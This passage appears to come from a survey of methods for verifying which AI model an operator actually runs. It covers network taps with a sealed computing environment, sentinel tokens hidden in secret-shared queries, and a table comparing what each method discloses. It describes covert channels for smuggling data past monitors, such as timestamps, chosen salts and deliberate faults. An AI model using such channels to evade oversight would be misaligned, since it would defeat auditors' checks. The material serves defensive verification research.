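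The auditor never handles the weights or the traffic, so its best chance of stealing them is to hide data in something it is allowed to receive. The tap doesn't timestamp its digests, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a message. Equipment controlled by the operator receives the tap's light signal and sends out a new one, which removes anything hidden in the light or its timing.

The guessing attack also applies to packet digests. Cankaya leaves open how many packets each digest should cover, and without a salt, the contents of a short, predictable group would be easy to guess. The operator would have to choose the salt, because a malicious tap could try many salts until the digest encoded stolen data.

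A malicious cluster can also disagree with the others on purpose, which stops the environment from releasing a result. Each of these faults can leak one bit to the auditor, such as whether the model's name begins with a certain letter. Stealing a 140-gigabyte model this way would take more than a trillion faults. But Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, so the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

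### Cost, trust and machines without taps

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. This may be possible, because taps are ordinary equipment and the number of random checks doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, used 60 devices to record its traffic. But nobody has built the full system, so these figures are goals. The tap cost estimate assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the traffic from customers' requests and answers, and Cankaya lists the actual mix as an open question. Cankaya also knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic in the required way.

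A more serious objection is that the sealed environment puts the weights and the customers' data in one place, next to a computer that the auditor supplied. Cankaya replies that each side has to trust only its own cluster. A cheat could get a false result released only by compromising all the clusters in the same way at the same time. The environment might fill only three server racks, so the parties could guard it much more closely than a whole data centre. There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where researchers have built devices that measure a warhead in secret and show inspectors only whether it passed.

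This works only if the clusters don't share a weakness, which is hard to guarantee. That difficulty is also why Cankaya doesn't rely on a single chip that both sides trust. Researchers have altered chips during manufacture in ways that are almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

The clusters' results must also match exactly, but different hardware rounds differently. Cankaya's solution has the operator record the batch size and other settings so that software can imitate the original rounding. This has worked for a model with 4 billion parameters, but the software is an early version that Cankaya has not optimised for speed.

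The design also depends on all communication passing through the taps, but an operator could try to send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes sensors, jamming and filters, and thinks they could realistically keep such channels below a few kilobits a second but not eliminate them. To find hidden work on the monitored machines, the auditor could fill their memory with random data and request random pieces of it within a short time limit. A machine that had used the space for something else could not answer in time. To Cankaya's knowledge, no one has yet demonstrated a way to tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

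None of this helps with a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. When one government audits another, finding such a data centre depends mainly on politics and intelligence gathering. In the bank's case, applicants' receipts would help, because an answer that appears in a receipt but not in the tapped traffic must have come from another machine.

Cankaya would replace the sealed environment with zero-knowledge proofs once they are practical, so no computer supplied by the auditor would handle the operator's data. This is more plausible now that generating proofs has recently become less computationally intensive. However, the proofs would also have to reproduce the floating-point rounding of the real service, which nobody has done for a large model.

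### Checks based on private computation

The designs above protect the operator's secrets from the auditor. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) instead hides the user's question from the operator and uses this to check which model ran.

Some existing methods let computers work on data they can't read. In secure multi-party computation, the user splits each number between two or more servers. To hide a 7, for example, the user might give one server 40 and the other −33. Neither share alone reveals anything about the number, but the servers can run the model together and return shares of the answer.

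Before splitting the question, the user inserts three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions. A trusted party has already computed a public table of the scores that the declared model gives after these tokens. The sentinels don't affect the other tokens, so the answer doesn't change. The servers can't tell which tokens are sentinels, so they can't run the declared model only on those. In a 100-token question, there are 176,851 ways to place three sentinels.

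The scores separate models clearly. When the researchers changed only the batch size, the total difference between two sets of scores was at most 10.9. It was at least 3,499 for an 8-bit version and 471 after one step of further training. They recommend treating two models as different if the total exceeds 15 to 20.

The servers could still skip some of the work. If they skip one token at random, there is a 97% chance that it isn't one of the three sentinels. In a second version, the user also adds one of 100 noise patterns to every ordinary token. A small program then tries to recognise the pattern from the model's final activations. If the servers skip a token, they have at most a 1% chance of guessing its pattern.

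This version can reject honest servers. The program recognises the pattern at a given token about 99% of the time. If its errors at different tokens are independent, it gets every token right in only 37% of 100-token questions, so the user would reject most honest answers to questions of that length. The user could allow a few mismatches, but then the servers could skip a few tokens. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the method can both reject honest servers and accept dishonest ones.

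Generating one token with a 7-billion-parameter model took 22 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for a zero-knowledge proof with zkLLM. Newer proof systems such as Sable are much faster, so that advantage has probably disappeared.

The method also assumes that the weights are public, so it would protect applicants from the bank but would not protect the bank's model from the regulator. If all the servers collude, they can combine their shares, read the question and find the sentinels. The method suits a customer who rents an open model from several companies that don't trust each other.

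### Disclosure compared

The table assumes that operators salt their digests and that zero-knowledge proofs include the part that hides the weights.

| Evidence | What the auditor sees | What stays hidden | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log with outside witnesses | Number and order of requests, changes of version | Prompts, weights, questions | The operator, for the truth of each entry |
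| Hardware report | Digests of software and weights, usually the server's code | Weights, questions | The chip's manufacturer and whoever can reach the machine |
| Record of the execution path | Branches taken, number of layers, length of the answer | Weights and most data | The maker of the protected hardware |
| Full rerun | Weights, prompts, question, seed | Almost nothing | Nobody else |
| Random path | Some weights and activations, more with every check | Weights not yet opened | The operator not to forge activations |
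| Zero-knowledge proof | Question, answer, usually the architecture, possibly timing and failures | Weights | Nobody, if the cryptography and the checking program are sound |
| Test on outputs | Answers | Everything else | The source of the reference answers |
| Taps and sealed environment | Digests of traffic, the agreed result | Weights, prompts, questions, answers | Its own cluster and the physical guards |
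| Private computation | Its own question, the model's scores or final activations, public weights | The question, from the operator | At least one server not to collude, and whoever computed the reference scores |
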